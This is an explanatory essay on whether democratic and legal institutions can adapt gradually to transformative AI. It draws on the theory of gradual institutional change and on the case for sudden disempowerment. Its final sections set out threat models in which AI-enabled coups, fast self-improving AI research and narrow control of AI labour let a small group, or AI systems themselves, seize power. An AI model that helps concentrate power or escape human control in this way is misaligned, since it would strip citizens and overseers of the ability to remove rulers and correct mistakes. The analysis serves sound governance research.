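# Can Democratic and Legal Institutions Adapt Gradually to Transformative AI?

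## The question and the terms it needs

Legislatures, courts, agencies and elections determine who holds power in a democracy and what they may do with it. Researchers in political science and artificial intelligence (AI) governance disagree about what will happen to these institutions if AI reshapes the economy and the distribution of power as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Some expect the institutions to adapt step by step, as they have before. Others expect AI to change too quickly for them to keep up, or expect the adaptation itself to leave people with less and less say. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about how institutions change, which political scientists were studying long before AI made the subject more urgent.

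### An institution that kept its name

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), by the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, opens with the example of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. The Lords grew out of informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century. By the early nineteenth century, its members inherited their seats and were central to British politics. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it but never did, despite having several chances. Instead, Liberal, Conservative and Labour governments changed it piece by piece.

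The first of these changes arose from a dispute in 1909, when the Lords refused to pass the budget of David Lloyd George, the Liberal finance minister. Two general elections followed. The Parliament Act 1911 then replaced the Lords' power to veto most bills with a power to delay them for up to two years, which a further Act cut to one year in 1949. According to UK Parliament's guide *The Parliament Acts*, the Lords can still block a bill that would prolong the life of a Parliament. A majority in the elected House of Commons therefore cannot postpone the next election on its own.

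Membership changed later. From 1958 governments could appoint life peers, who sit until they die or retire and cannot pass the seat to an heir. In 1999 a Labour government removed most hereditary members and let up to 92 stay. The last of them lost the right to sit on 29 April 2026, according to the House of Lords Library, but the government gave 29 of them life peerages.

Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber?*, found that the 1999 reform made the House of Lords more assertive, though many observers had expected it to produce a tame chamber. The reform removed 667 members and changed no formal power, but it ended the Conservative Party's dominance. No party then had a majority, and peers had more reason to think their votes legitimate. Between 2001 and 2005 the Labour government lost an average of 63 votes a year in the Lords, against 27 in the two years before the reform and 12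 under the Conservative government of 1992 to 1997. The raw counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Lords had always given Labour governments more trouble, and the average under Labour in 1974 to 1979 was 75. Russell acknowledged this problem and, after also looking at how ministers responded to the chamber, still concluded that the reform had strengthened it.

Unlock Democracy's *The House of Lords is increasingly illegitimate* (2026) argues that removing hereditary peers cannot make the chamber legitimate while prime ministers choose the replacements. Keir Starmer had appointed 96 peers by then. A chamber whose members owe their seats to the prime minister may not check the government for long.

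An institution here means a lasting set of rules and practices, together with the people who interpret and enforce them. It bends when its form or rules change but it still does the job that justifies it, such as holding rulers to account. It breaks when it stops doing that job, whether it is abolished or keeps its building, ceremonies and name.

Whether the Lords bent or broke depends on which job one has in mind. In 1800 the chamber gave great landowners a hold on government, and a landowner of that time would say that it broke. Its justification today, if it has one, is that it examines bills and makes ministers explain themselves, and Russell's evidence suggests that it does this better than it did before 1999. Mahoney and Thelen describe how monarchies dwindled into "institutional vestiges" as parliaments grew up around them. The crowns survived but lost the job of ruling, which makes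 them broken institutions on this definition, though few democrats regret it. So a break is a loss only where the job was worth doing, and the survival of a name doesn't show whether an institution bent or broke.

### Three tests of function

People can disagree about which jobs democratic and legal institutions should do. Three questions cover most of what people want from these institutions, and an observer can check the answer to each.

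**Can rulers be replaced peacefully?** The philosopher Karl Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, thought political theory should ask how to constitute a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than "who should rule?", the question it had pursued for two thousand years. Scheduled elections do not guarantee that people can do this. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, considers a regime democratic only if people are free to remove their government as well as to choose it.

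Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) offers a simple model of why anyone with an army would accept losing an election. The winner takes a share *x* of what government controls, with *x* above one half, and the loser gets 1 − *x*. The loser compares 1 − *x* now plus the value of future chances to win with the net value of rebelling. The winner makes a similar comparison before deciding whether to hold the next election. Democracy survives as long as both sides do better by following the rules than by fighting.

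Suppose, using invented numbers, that each term in office is worth 100, of which the winner gets 70 and the loser 30. Each side has an even chance of winning the next election, and neither looks beyond that term. The loser expects 30 now and 50 later, or 80 in all. If fighting offers an even chance of taking everything in both terms but brings losses of 40, it is worth 60, so the loser waits. The winner expects 120 from keeping to the rules and has even less reason to fight. But if the winner has forces that would prevail nine times in ten with losses of only 10, seizing power is worth 170, and self-interest no longer gives the winner a reason to hold another election.

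Przeworski saw this weakness. He argued that votes help keep the peace because the side with more voters would probably win a fight, but that this no longer holds once the ability to wage war becomes "professionalized and technical". He was not writing about AI, but armed forces that need very few people would also weaken the link between numbers and military strength. He also had reassuring evidence that, up to the time he wrote, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. But all the democracies above that level relied on human labour for their economies and armies.

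**Can an ordinary person enforce a right against a powerful party?** Lord Bingham, one of Britain's most senior judges, argued in a 2006 University of Cambridge lecture on the rule of law that laws should bind all persons and authorities, public or private, and that all should be entitled to their benefit. People must therefore be able to take a genuine civil dispute to court "without prohibitive cost or inordinate delay". He worried that cuts to legal aid, the public money that pays for poorer people's lawyers, had weakened a guarantee of justice without anyone noticing. People in this position still have the right in law but cannot afford to enforce it.

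The powerful party can also be private. In December 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, revised its standard list of rule-of-law requirements, partly with technology in mind. *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) notes that private actors increasingly hold power comparable to that of public bodies, and sometimes greater, and that the law must control the abuse of power whoever holds it. It adds that courts have relied on the premise that an individual human made the decision and can answer for it, and that new technology affects this premise.

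**Can mistakes be found and corrected?** In *The epistemology of democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared three accounts of how democracies gain knowledge. She preferred that of the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democratic politics as a kind of experiment. Citizens in different positions notice different problems, and elections and protests carry that knowledge to the people who make policy. If citizens are silenced, or officials have a reason to ignore them, the errors remain uncorrected.

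Tocqueville made a related point in *Democracy in America* in the 1830s. He thought the laws of democracies were mostly clumsy, but that Americans had the great advantage of being able "to commit faults which they may afterward repair". He added that the community must be able to survive the bad laws while it waits for better ones. A country can repeal a foolish tariff after ten years, but nobody could undo a mistake that gave someone irreversible power.

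These questions make more sense when asked of a whole system of government than of any single body within it. The House of Lords, for example, fails the first question on its own because voters can't remove its members. But its remaining veto protects the elections in which voters can remove members of the Commons.

### Transformative AI and where AI stands now

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on effects, so it covers both a single dominant system and millions of modest ones, whether the change takes two years or forty. It includes power because the Industrial Revolution also changed who held power. For example, the Labour Party that wanted to abolish the House of Lords drew its strength from industrial workers.

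By that measure AI was not yet transformative in late 2026, though it already did a good deal of skilled work. OpenAI tested how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did research work. Of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026). Their success rate ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to turn a proof of about 15,000 pages into a version that a computer can check. In September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to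 people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026). The wider economy showed no comparable jump. US output per hour grew over the year at a rate at the low end of its recent range, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026).

### Why timing matters

Historical institutionalism is the school of political science that explains institutions by their history, the timing of events and conflicts over power. Its members, who include Mahoney and Thelen, tend to treat a rule as the settlement of an old struggle, which may or may not suit present needs.

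Old settlements last because of path dependence, which means that early choices become harder to reverse over time. People spend money setting up an arrangement, learn to work within it, coordinate with others who do the same, and plan on its staying. Those who gain from it acquire the means to defend it. Mahoney and Thelen take an example from the political scientist Alan Jacobs. President Franklin Roosevelt financed US Social Security, the public pension system, through contributions to stop populist politicians from expanding it recklessly. Long after the populist threat had faded, the same provision protected the pensions against conservatives who wanted to cut them, which nobody had planned. Early rules on who may inspect an AI system, or who answers for its decisions, could prove just as durable and have unplanned effects of their own, although Mahoney and Thelen caution that complete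 lock-in seems to be rare.

A critical juncture is a short period in which normal constraints loosen and choices have lasting effects. Wars and revolutions are the usual examples, and the British crisis of 1909 to 1911 somewhat resembles them. Within about two years, the House of Lords went from being able to veto almost anything to mostly being able only to delay. The 1911 Act also promised to replace the hereditary chamber with one constituted on a popular basis, but, as Russell notes, no government ever did so. Hereditary members remained for another 115 years. That delay matters for anyone reassured by the example of the Lords, because OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on those research tasks in seven months.

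### The positions in dispute

One position holds that gradual change will be enough. Its supporters can point out that institutions change without a rupture when people replace old rules, add new ones beside them, let old ones become irrelevant or use them for new purposes. On this view, legislatures and courts need to keep correcting themselves as transformative AI arrives, but they do not need to foresee it. The position depends on the assumption that they will have the time and power to make those corrections.

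Those who fear abrupt disempowerment reject that assumption. They argue that AI could give decisive power to a small group, or to AI systems themselves, before a legislature could finish its hearings or a court could hear an appeal. The disagreement depends largely on how quickly power could shift and on whether an advantage in AI would become an advantage in force, in which case Przeworski's bargain fails.

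A different worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any sudden event. If AI replaces people bit by bit in work, government and culture, each step may be lawful and even popular, and elections and courts would continue. But people would matter less as governments had less need to consult, tax and persuade them. Institutional adaptation would then be how people lose influence, so a record of smooth change would not show that they had kept it. Someone can hold this view and also fear a sudden seizure of power.

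No single body of evidence can decide between these positions. Historical cases show how institutions behaved under wars, emergencies and economic upheaval, over periods long enough to see the outcome, but none involves an economy that no longer needs most people's labour. What legislatures, courts, agencies and AI companies have done up to December 2026 concerns AI directly, but not yet transformative AI, and a new statute is evidence only of activity until someone uses it to stop or remedy a harm. Experiments can isolate a single effect, such as whether advice from an AI system changes an official's decision, but in settings far smaller than a state. Surveys record what people believe and want. Forecasts give numerical estimates for events that have no close precedent, and forecasters' past accuracy on shorter-term questions is only a partial guide to how far to trust these estimates.

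## The theory of gradual institutional change

The case for gradual adaptation draws on about twenty years of work by historical institutionalists on how institutions change between crises. Most of their cases concern pensions, job training and labour law in rich countries, so the theory helps with AI only if the same causes of change are present.

### The objection to change by shock

Theories of institutions long explained stability better than change. In the usual account, known as punctuated equilibrium, institutions stay much the same until an outside shock such as a war or revolution breaks them, and people then build new ones. Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck worked on an alternative. In their introduction to the collection *Beyond Continuity* (Streeck and Thelen 2005), they argued that scholars lacked the tools to describe how much welfare states and labour markets were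 changing in the rich democracies. Researchers tended to record each change as a minor adjustment that kept the old system running.

Scholars already had good accounts of how institutions adapt and collapse, but they had little to say about slow transformation. *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies* (Thelen 2009) describes a remedy, which was to separate the speed of a change from its result. A shock can destroy an institution, or the institution can survive and return much as it was. Slow change can be mere adaptation, or small steps can add up until the institution does something quite different.

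Thelen's main example is German vocational training, which she traced over about a century. An authoritarian government created the core of the system in 1897 to support independent craftsmen as a counterweight to a revolutionary workers' movement, and gave neither industry nor unions a part in it. Unions opposed the system at first but came to support it as more of their members earned qualifications through it, and by the late twentieth century it was central to cooperation between employers and unions. Germany lost two world wars, lived under foreign occupation and changed regime several times, but the most important revisions to the training system happened outside those upheavals.

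One training system cannot show how often institutions change this way. Thelen also accepts that some change is abrupt, such as the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. But the German case does show that an institution can survive enormous shocks largely intact and then be transformed in quieter years.

### Where change gets in

Mahoney and Thelen start from the idea that institutions distribute money and power unequally. People who benefit from a rule therefore have to work to maintain it, by keeping their allies and continuing to win arguments about what the rule means. If their power declines, the rule is likely to change.

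Mahoney and Thelen emphasize compliance, meaning whether and how people follow and enforce a rule. Change often begins in the gap between a rule and what officials, judges and ordinary people do with it. Some gaps exist because no rule can cover every situation and its drafters cannot foresee the future. Others exist because the drafters disagreed and settled on vague wording. Rules also rest on unwritten assumptions, and when those stop holding, a rule can work differently even though its text hasn't changed.

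The people who enforce a rule are also often not the people who wrote it. Mahoney and Thelen illustrate this with Robert Lieberman's study of US anti-discrimination law. The provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination at work, nearly failed in Congress. Its supporters saved it with a compromise that left the law very weak, more or less on purpose. Agency officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly, which turned the law into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world, though Congress had not voted for one.

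Enforcers can also weaken a law. The same US statutes on workplace safety and union organising have had very different effects under different presidents, depending on whom each president appointed and how vigorously those appointees enforced the rules.

### Four modes of change

Displacement means that people replace old rules with new ones. This can happen quickly, as in a revolution, or slowly. In China and Cuba, market institutions grew in competition with state-run ones, which weakened as more people moved to the market.

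Layering adds new rules on top of or beside old ones. Mahoney and Thelen's example is the school voucher, which lets parents spend public money at a school of their choice. A government can introduce vouchers without changing the existing system of neighbourhood schools and local funding. But if enough families leave, the neighbourhood schools may lose the pupils and support they depend on. In Europe, social democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public pension schemes but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones, which conservatives hope will gradually become more important.

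Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world has changed and nobody updates it. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which was strong in the countryside, neglected to move parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there. In a hypothetical case where a rural district shrinks to 100,000 voters, an urban one grows to 300,000, and each still elects one member, a rural vote comes to count three times as much as an urban one without any new law. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it.

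Drift can be deliberate. Galvin and Hacker (2020) point out in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that politicians who want an unpopular result can often get it by blocking updates to a popular law, which attracts less attention than repealing it.

In conversion, the text of a rule also stays the same, but people deliberately reinterpret it or use it for a new purpose. The US Constitution gives Congress the power "to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the several states". Supporters of labour rights in the 1930s and of civil rights in the 1960s relied on broad readings of this clause. From the 1990s, the Supreme Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist read it more narrowly and used it to limit Congress's powers.

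### Which mode to expect

Mahoney and Thelen use two factors to predict which mode of change will occur. The first is the strength of veto possibilities, meaning the chances that defenders of the existing rules have to block a change. The second is how much discretion officials or judges have in interpreting and enforcing the rules. Each combination favours one mode and one kind of change agent, their term for a person who brings the change about.

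| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto possibilities** | Layering, by subversives | Drift, by parasitic symbionts |
| **Weak veto possibilities** | Displacement, by insurrectionaries | Conversion, by opportunists |

Strong veto possibilities make displacement difficult because a rule's defenders can block its repeal. They also hinder conversion, because defenders can often block a new interpretation as well as a new text. But a veto is of little use against drift, because defenders would have to pass new measures to keep the rule effective. It also does not necessarily prevent layering, which leaves the old rule unchanged.

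Discretion matters because conversion requires a rule that people can plausibly read in more than one way. Drift, according to Mahoney and Thelen, requires a rule whose enforcement can weaken. If a rule is precise and officials apply it strictly, those who dislike it must add to it or replace it.

Change agents differ in whether they want to keep the institution and whether they obey its rules. Insurrectionaries and subversives both want to get rid of it, but insurrectionaries campaign openly while subversives follow its rules and hide their aim. Under Brazil's military government, for example, health activists worked inside the system to build local services that ran on a different principle. These services became the basis of a universal health system after the return to democracy.

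Parasitic symbionts want an institution to survive because they benefit from it, but their actions defeat its purpose. In Kenya, swindlers sold forged land documents to people who trusted land titles. The fraud depended on that trust, but each sale gave people less reason for it. Politicians let the fraud continue and offered to protect people's property in return for political support. Opportunists have no settled view of the institution and use whatever openings it offers.

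The same person may play different roles in different disputes. Opportunists can matter a great deal, because their usual inaction helps keep existing rules in place and they may join the insurrectionaries once change looks likely.

Thelen applied the table to Germany and found that outright displacement was rare. She found layering in social insurance, where unions and their allies could block repeal but could not stop new schemes from growing alongside the old one. She found drift in collective bargaining, where agreements remained in force but covered a shrinking share of workers.

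Thelen's only example of conversion was an attempt. German law allowed local deals to depart from an industry-wide wage agreement if this benefited the worker. Employers argued in court that lower pay in exchange for job security was a benefit. They could have asked parliament to change the law, but unions and social democrats would probably have blocked the change. When she wrote, the unions had so far won in court. This case complicates the table because the strength of a veto depends on where a dispute takes place, and people with good lawyers have some choice about where to take it.

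### A worked example: who may prescribe

Suppose the law allows only licensed physicians to prescribe drugs, and software becomes able to do it as well as most physicians. Utah has already approved pilots in which software issues some prescriptions. The rule exists so that someone competent checks whether a drug is safe for the patient, and the patient knows whom to hold responsible if it is not. Software companies and patients who cannot find a doctor want the rule changed, and the medical profession mostly opposes this.

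In displacement, the legislature repeals the rule and lets any person or system prescribe after passing a set test. Companies and patient groups, the insurrectionaries in this case, campaign openly for the repeal, and the medical profession lacks the votes to stop them.

With layering, the legislature keeps the physician rule but adds an exemption letting software renew prescriptions for a short list of common drugs. Supporters present this as a way to save doctors' time. Each year they add a few drugs to the list, and after ten years software issues most prescriptions under the exemption. In the theory's terms, those who wanted this outcome from the start were subversives, and they never had to defeat the physician rule in a vote.

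Drift can change an institution without a new law. Suppose software drafts each prescription and a physician approves it. A physician who handles 20 prescriptions in an eight-hour day can spend 24 minutes on each. If the clinic raises the number to 400, the physician has 72 seconds for each, and the approval becomes a formality. The medical board could set a daily limit but does not, perhaps because clinics lobby against one. The clinics are parasitic symbionts, since they profit from the public's trust in a physician's signature while undermining the review it is supposed to represent.

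In conversion, the medical board or a court decides that a physician "prescribes" whenever software acts under the physician's licence, even if the physician never sees the case. Hospitals that had not objected to the old interpretation act as opportunists by taking advantage of the new one. Conversion differs from drift because someone with authority has deliberately given the words a new use.

Any of these routes could preserve or defeat the rule's purpose. A new statute might protect patients better than the old rule did if it required testing, reports of harm and a named party who must compensate injured patients. A layered exemption could include the same protections or leave them out. In the drift example, the law looks the same and the patient still sees a doctor's name on the prescription, but the check has largely gone.

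### What the theory predicts for AI law

Mahoney and Thelen did not write about AI, so any prediction about AI law based on their table is an inference. Evidence should at least be able to contradict it.

The US federal government has many veto points. A bill usually needs approval from both chambers, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature, and courts may then strike it down. Congress is therefore unlikely to replace many old statutes with comprehensive AI codes. Where existing rules are precise, new AI rules are likely to be mostly exemptions, pilot schemes and extra duties added to them. Where existing rules are vague, as with a duty to take reasonable care, the text is likely to stay the same while AI changes what the rule does in practice.

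People who lose from this will probably also take their demands elsewhere. Galvin and Hacker found that groups hurt by drift usually look for venues their opponents do not block, which in the United States would include state legislatures.

A government with a secure parliamentary majority faces fewer vetoes, as in Britain, where the upper house can delay most bills but not block them. The theory predicts that such a government will replace precise rules outright when they get in its way, and that its ministers and regulators will put vague ones to new uses. The next government could reverse these changes just as easily, so AI law would likely change more from one election to the next.

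Galvin and Hacker add that drift is most likely where parties are polarised, vetoes are strong and a law has no good built-in process for updates. A rule that covers only AI systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power should therefore lose its intended effect sooner than one that requires a regulator to reset the threshold every year.

If Congress replaced several major statutes with AI codes while all its veto points remained in place, that would count against the theory. So would a parliamentary government leaving outdated rules in place for years when it wanted to change them and had the votes. For a fair test, researchers would have to rate veto strength and discretion before they knew the outcome, because it is easy to find a category that fits afterwards.

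### How well the theory holds up

The table's drift cell is doubtful. Mahoney and Thelen associate drift with high discretion, but the minimum wage drifts even though it is a fixed number that leaves officials almost no discretion. In 2015, Hacker and colleagues tied drift not to discretion but to how sensitive a rule's effects are to its surroundings, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. This later account seems better, and it implies that drift is a wider danger for AI law, because precise rules can drift too.

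In *When do institutions “bite”?*, the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia makes the broader criticism that theories of gradual change treat institutions as too easy to reshape. They explain how people reinterpret rules and build coalitions from below, but don't adequately explain how existing institutions help those in charge stop these efforts. He describes two ways institutions do this.

One is through categories that many laws share. After 1949, West Germany built its rules on parties, associations, free expression, assembly and public employment around a distinction between legitimate politics and activity that threatened the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". People often argued about how officials applied these rules, and compliance was never complete, but the distinction stayed fairly stable for sixty-five years. Capoccia argues that judges and officials care about their reputations,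 so they tend to stick to categories that the public accepts and other laws repeat.

The same thing could slow conversion in the prescribing example. If licensing, malpractice, insurance and pharmacy law all assume a physician is human, a medical board that reads the word differently will conflict with all of them.

The other way is to control the timing of reform. When a scandal makes the public demand reform, those in charge may have to discuss it, but if they can decide when to act, they can set up a committee and wait until people lose interest. Capoccia draws on Pepper Culpepper's research into company law. French politicians reacted to financial scandals in the 2000s by calling for tighter rules on executive pay, but repeatedly left the matter to industry committees and self-regulation, and business avoided any substantial binding limits. In the Netherlands in the 1990s, the government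 spent two years negotiating with managers over the rights of small shareholders. By then the press had lost interest, and lobbyists blocked even the weak compromise the talks produced.

Capoccia presents these illustrations as additions to the theory, which he does not want to abandon. They still weaken its supporters' sometimes reassuring argument that the losers of one political battle survive to fight the next. He replies that losers almost always survive, so their survival cannot explain why some institutions change and others do not. The comparison with company law is also worrying for AI, because both are technical subjects on which legislators depend on industry for expertise. Public outcry after an AI accident may fade before the committee investigating it has finished.

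Peter Hall, in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, his commentary on Mahoney and Thelen's volume, asks what it takes to build a coalition for reform. People who cannot tell how they would fare under new rules may prefer the existing ones. Their reassurance comes mostly from experience, and Hall cites Alan Jacobs's finding that pension reformers favoured schemes resembling ones they already knew. Legislators have little comparable experience with advanced AI, so uncertainty should make them hesitate. Small trials may therefore be worth more than their size suggests, because they supply a track record.

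Hall also describes change that needs no coalition. People may stop following a practice one by one. German employers transformed wage bargaining this way when they left their associations, without any formal agreement to change it. Offices could come to rely on AI in the same way, as each official finds it convenient to accept the software's draft. This kind of change is harder to oppose than a bill because there is no vote to win and nobody obvious to argue with.

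Hall admits that researchers do not yet know where change is typically slow and where it is abrupt, or whether one model fits legislatures, firms and elections alike. He wrote mainly about the political economy, so it is safer to use the theory to predict what will happen to pension rules than to elections.

### What the theory takes for granted

Gradual change of this kind needs time for conflict. People have to notice that a rule no longer works, find others with the same complaint, and go to court or win an election. Galvin and Hacker studied drift in US labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. In all four areas, drift led to new demands and new groups, but because the old policy stayed in place, those groups often had to settle for workarounds that caused new problems. Congress eventually passed major reforms in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability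 insurance. Galvin and Hacker chose cases with both outcomes, so their study can't show how often drift ends in reform. Even where reform succeeded, it took a long time. If AI shifted power within two years, many voters would have no national election in which to respond.

The theory also assumes that humans enforce the rules. Anti-discrimination law grew stronger because officials and judges made choices that Congress had not made for them. Capoccia's account likewise involves human judges who care about their reputations, and he notes that most work of this kind assumes a state able to enforce its rules. If AI systems took over much of the enforcement, discretion would probably pass to whoever instructs them. Those people could then apply a new reading of a law to every case on the same day, without having to persuade thousands of officials who might refuse or leak, so conversion, in Mahoney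 and Thelen's sense, would no longer be gradual.

Finally, opponents must keep some power. In the theory, people who lose under one institution can often use their position in another to fight back. For example, workers with little say in parliament might go on strike. Thelen writes only that losers "do not always go away", and Capoccia allows that they might disappear in a few extreme situations. Those situations are rare in the history of rich democracies, but they matter most here. If AI made strikers, soldiers and taxpayers easier to replace at about the same time, people who lost under one institution would have no position in another from which to fight back.

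### Whether the purpose survives

Even when all these conditions hold, gradual change can defeat an institution's purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business combinations that acted "in restraint of trade". Hacker and colleagues recount how corporations persuaded federal courts that workers who organised a union were also restraining trade, which turned the law against people it was not meant to restrain. This was conversion through the courts, the same process that strengthened the law against discrimination.

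In the 1980s, a Socialist government in France passed labour laws to give workers more say in their workplaces and to strengthen weak unions. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up forms of representation inside their own firms, which competed with the unions and weakened them further. Some of the ambiguity came from compromises within the coalition that passed the laws.

Mahoney and Thelen designed their table to explain how a rule is likely to change, not to judge the result. A forecaster could correctly predict that US rules for AI will arrive by layering and still not know whether people will be able to vote out their rulers, enforce their rights and get mistakes corrected. The theory gives good reason to think institutions can change a great deal without a rupture, but no reason to expect the change to be for the better.

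## The argument that sudden disempowerment leaves no time to adapt

Historical institutionalists mostly studied changes that took decades. Some AI researchers think AI could take political power away from the public much faster. The fullest statement of this view is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They write about AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, such as strategy and weapons research. They accept that AI in 2025 fell far short of this, but note that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

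The argument for abrupt disempowerment has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do AI research, and years of progress arrive in months.
2. The gains go mostly to a few people, or to the AI systems themselves.
3. AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
4. Power can then shift faster than institutions can notice, deliberate and act.

Someone can accept part of this argument and reject the rest. If AI replaced soldiers and officials over forty years, rulers would need people less, but voters and courts would have time to respond. If research sped up while armies and ministries were still staffed by people, an ambitious leader would have to win those people over. Davidson and his co-authors think that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could be dangerous even then. They worry most about a single project with a large lead,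 and about armies that have switched to autonomous systems.

### AI that speeds up its own development

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if a century of progress took place in a decade. At that pace, twenty years' worth of new technology would arrive in the two years for which the House of Lords could delay a bill after 1911, and forty years' worth would arrive in a four-year presidential term. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people would have no time for long deliberation or for slow trial and error, which is how Tocqueville thought democracies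 repaired their mistakes.

AI already does some AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured its agents' success rate on research tasks. The rate doubled on shorter tasks and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), nearly tripled between March and October, from 13% to 35%, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development". The agents are also expensive, with the heaviest users running up bills of $23,000 a day.

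These percentages cover only the work that researchers hand over, and they hand over very little of the high-level planning. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times as much agent running time produced 3.1 times as much science.

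Outside testers give a similarly mixed picture. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concluded that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval.

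*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate how much automation would be enough for an explosion. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because good ideas get harder to find and better AI might not speed up research enough to compensate. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms increases the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, but slows if the increase is smaller than 1%, unless people add staff or hardware.

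Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*return to research* × *extra research effort per point of AI ability* × *points gained from better algorithms* > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and estimate that models gain about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each new point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

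To roughly estimate the real figure, they used two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic that are 16 points apart. The earlier one came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. A gain of 15% per point would have compounded to more than ninefold.

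This is modest evidence that an explosion is not already under way. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect recent points to be worth more than early ones. They also admit that they have almost no direct evidence for the most important number in the formula. Even if progress never becomes self-sustaining, AI could improve quickly enough to strain a legislature as long as companies keep adding chips and staff.

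The main objection to an explosion is that research needs hardware as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training of models used 10%. A million AI researchers would soon run short of chips. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* makes the same point about OpenAI's agents, saying that computing power could matter more as other obstacles disappear. Data centres also need land, electricity and the tolerance of their neighbours. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

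Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two necessary steps, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI cuts one step's use by a factor of a hundred. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles, but further improvements to that step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt and think AI progress will very likely include some.

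They also think that AI is more likely to improve rapidly in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than in all subjects at once. The coup argument, however, relies on AI having a wide range of abilities, including political strategy, and nobody can run ten thousand trial elections to find out which strategy works. Uneven acceleration could therefore create serious dangers in computer security without much improving AI's political judgement.

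### Who gets the gains

Davidson and colleagues expect access to advanced AI to narrow, which would make fast progress a greater threat to democracy than if everybody had access. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. The first company to automate its research could pull ahead of the others, and a government might merge rival projects for security. Access could also narrow inside each company, because executives would have good reasons to keep dangerous abilities away from most of their staff and automated research would need fewer human researchers.

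To show how much labour this could let a few people control, they estimate how many copies of a human-level system AI companies could afford to run by 2030. If each copy needed no more computation than a human brain, the companies could run one to ten billion. A copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a person does, so the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

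The estimate is of how many copies companies could run if such a system existed, and it doesn't predict whether one will. The amount of computation in a human brain is also very uncertain, but the number doesn't have to be exact for the argument to work. If the lower figure were a thousand times too high, the copies would still do the work of five million people. Amazon employs about 1.5 million, a comparison Hadshar makes in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems.

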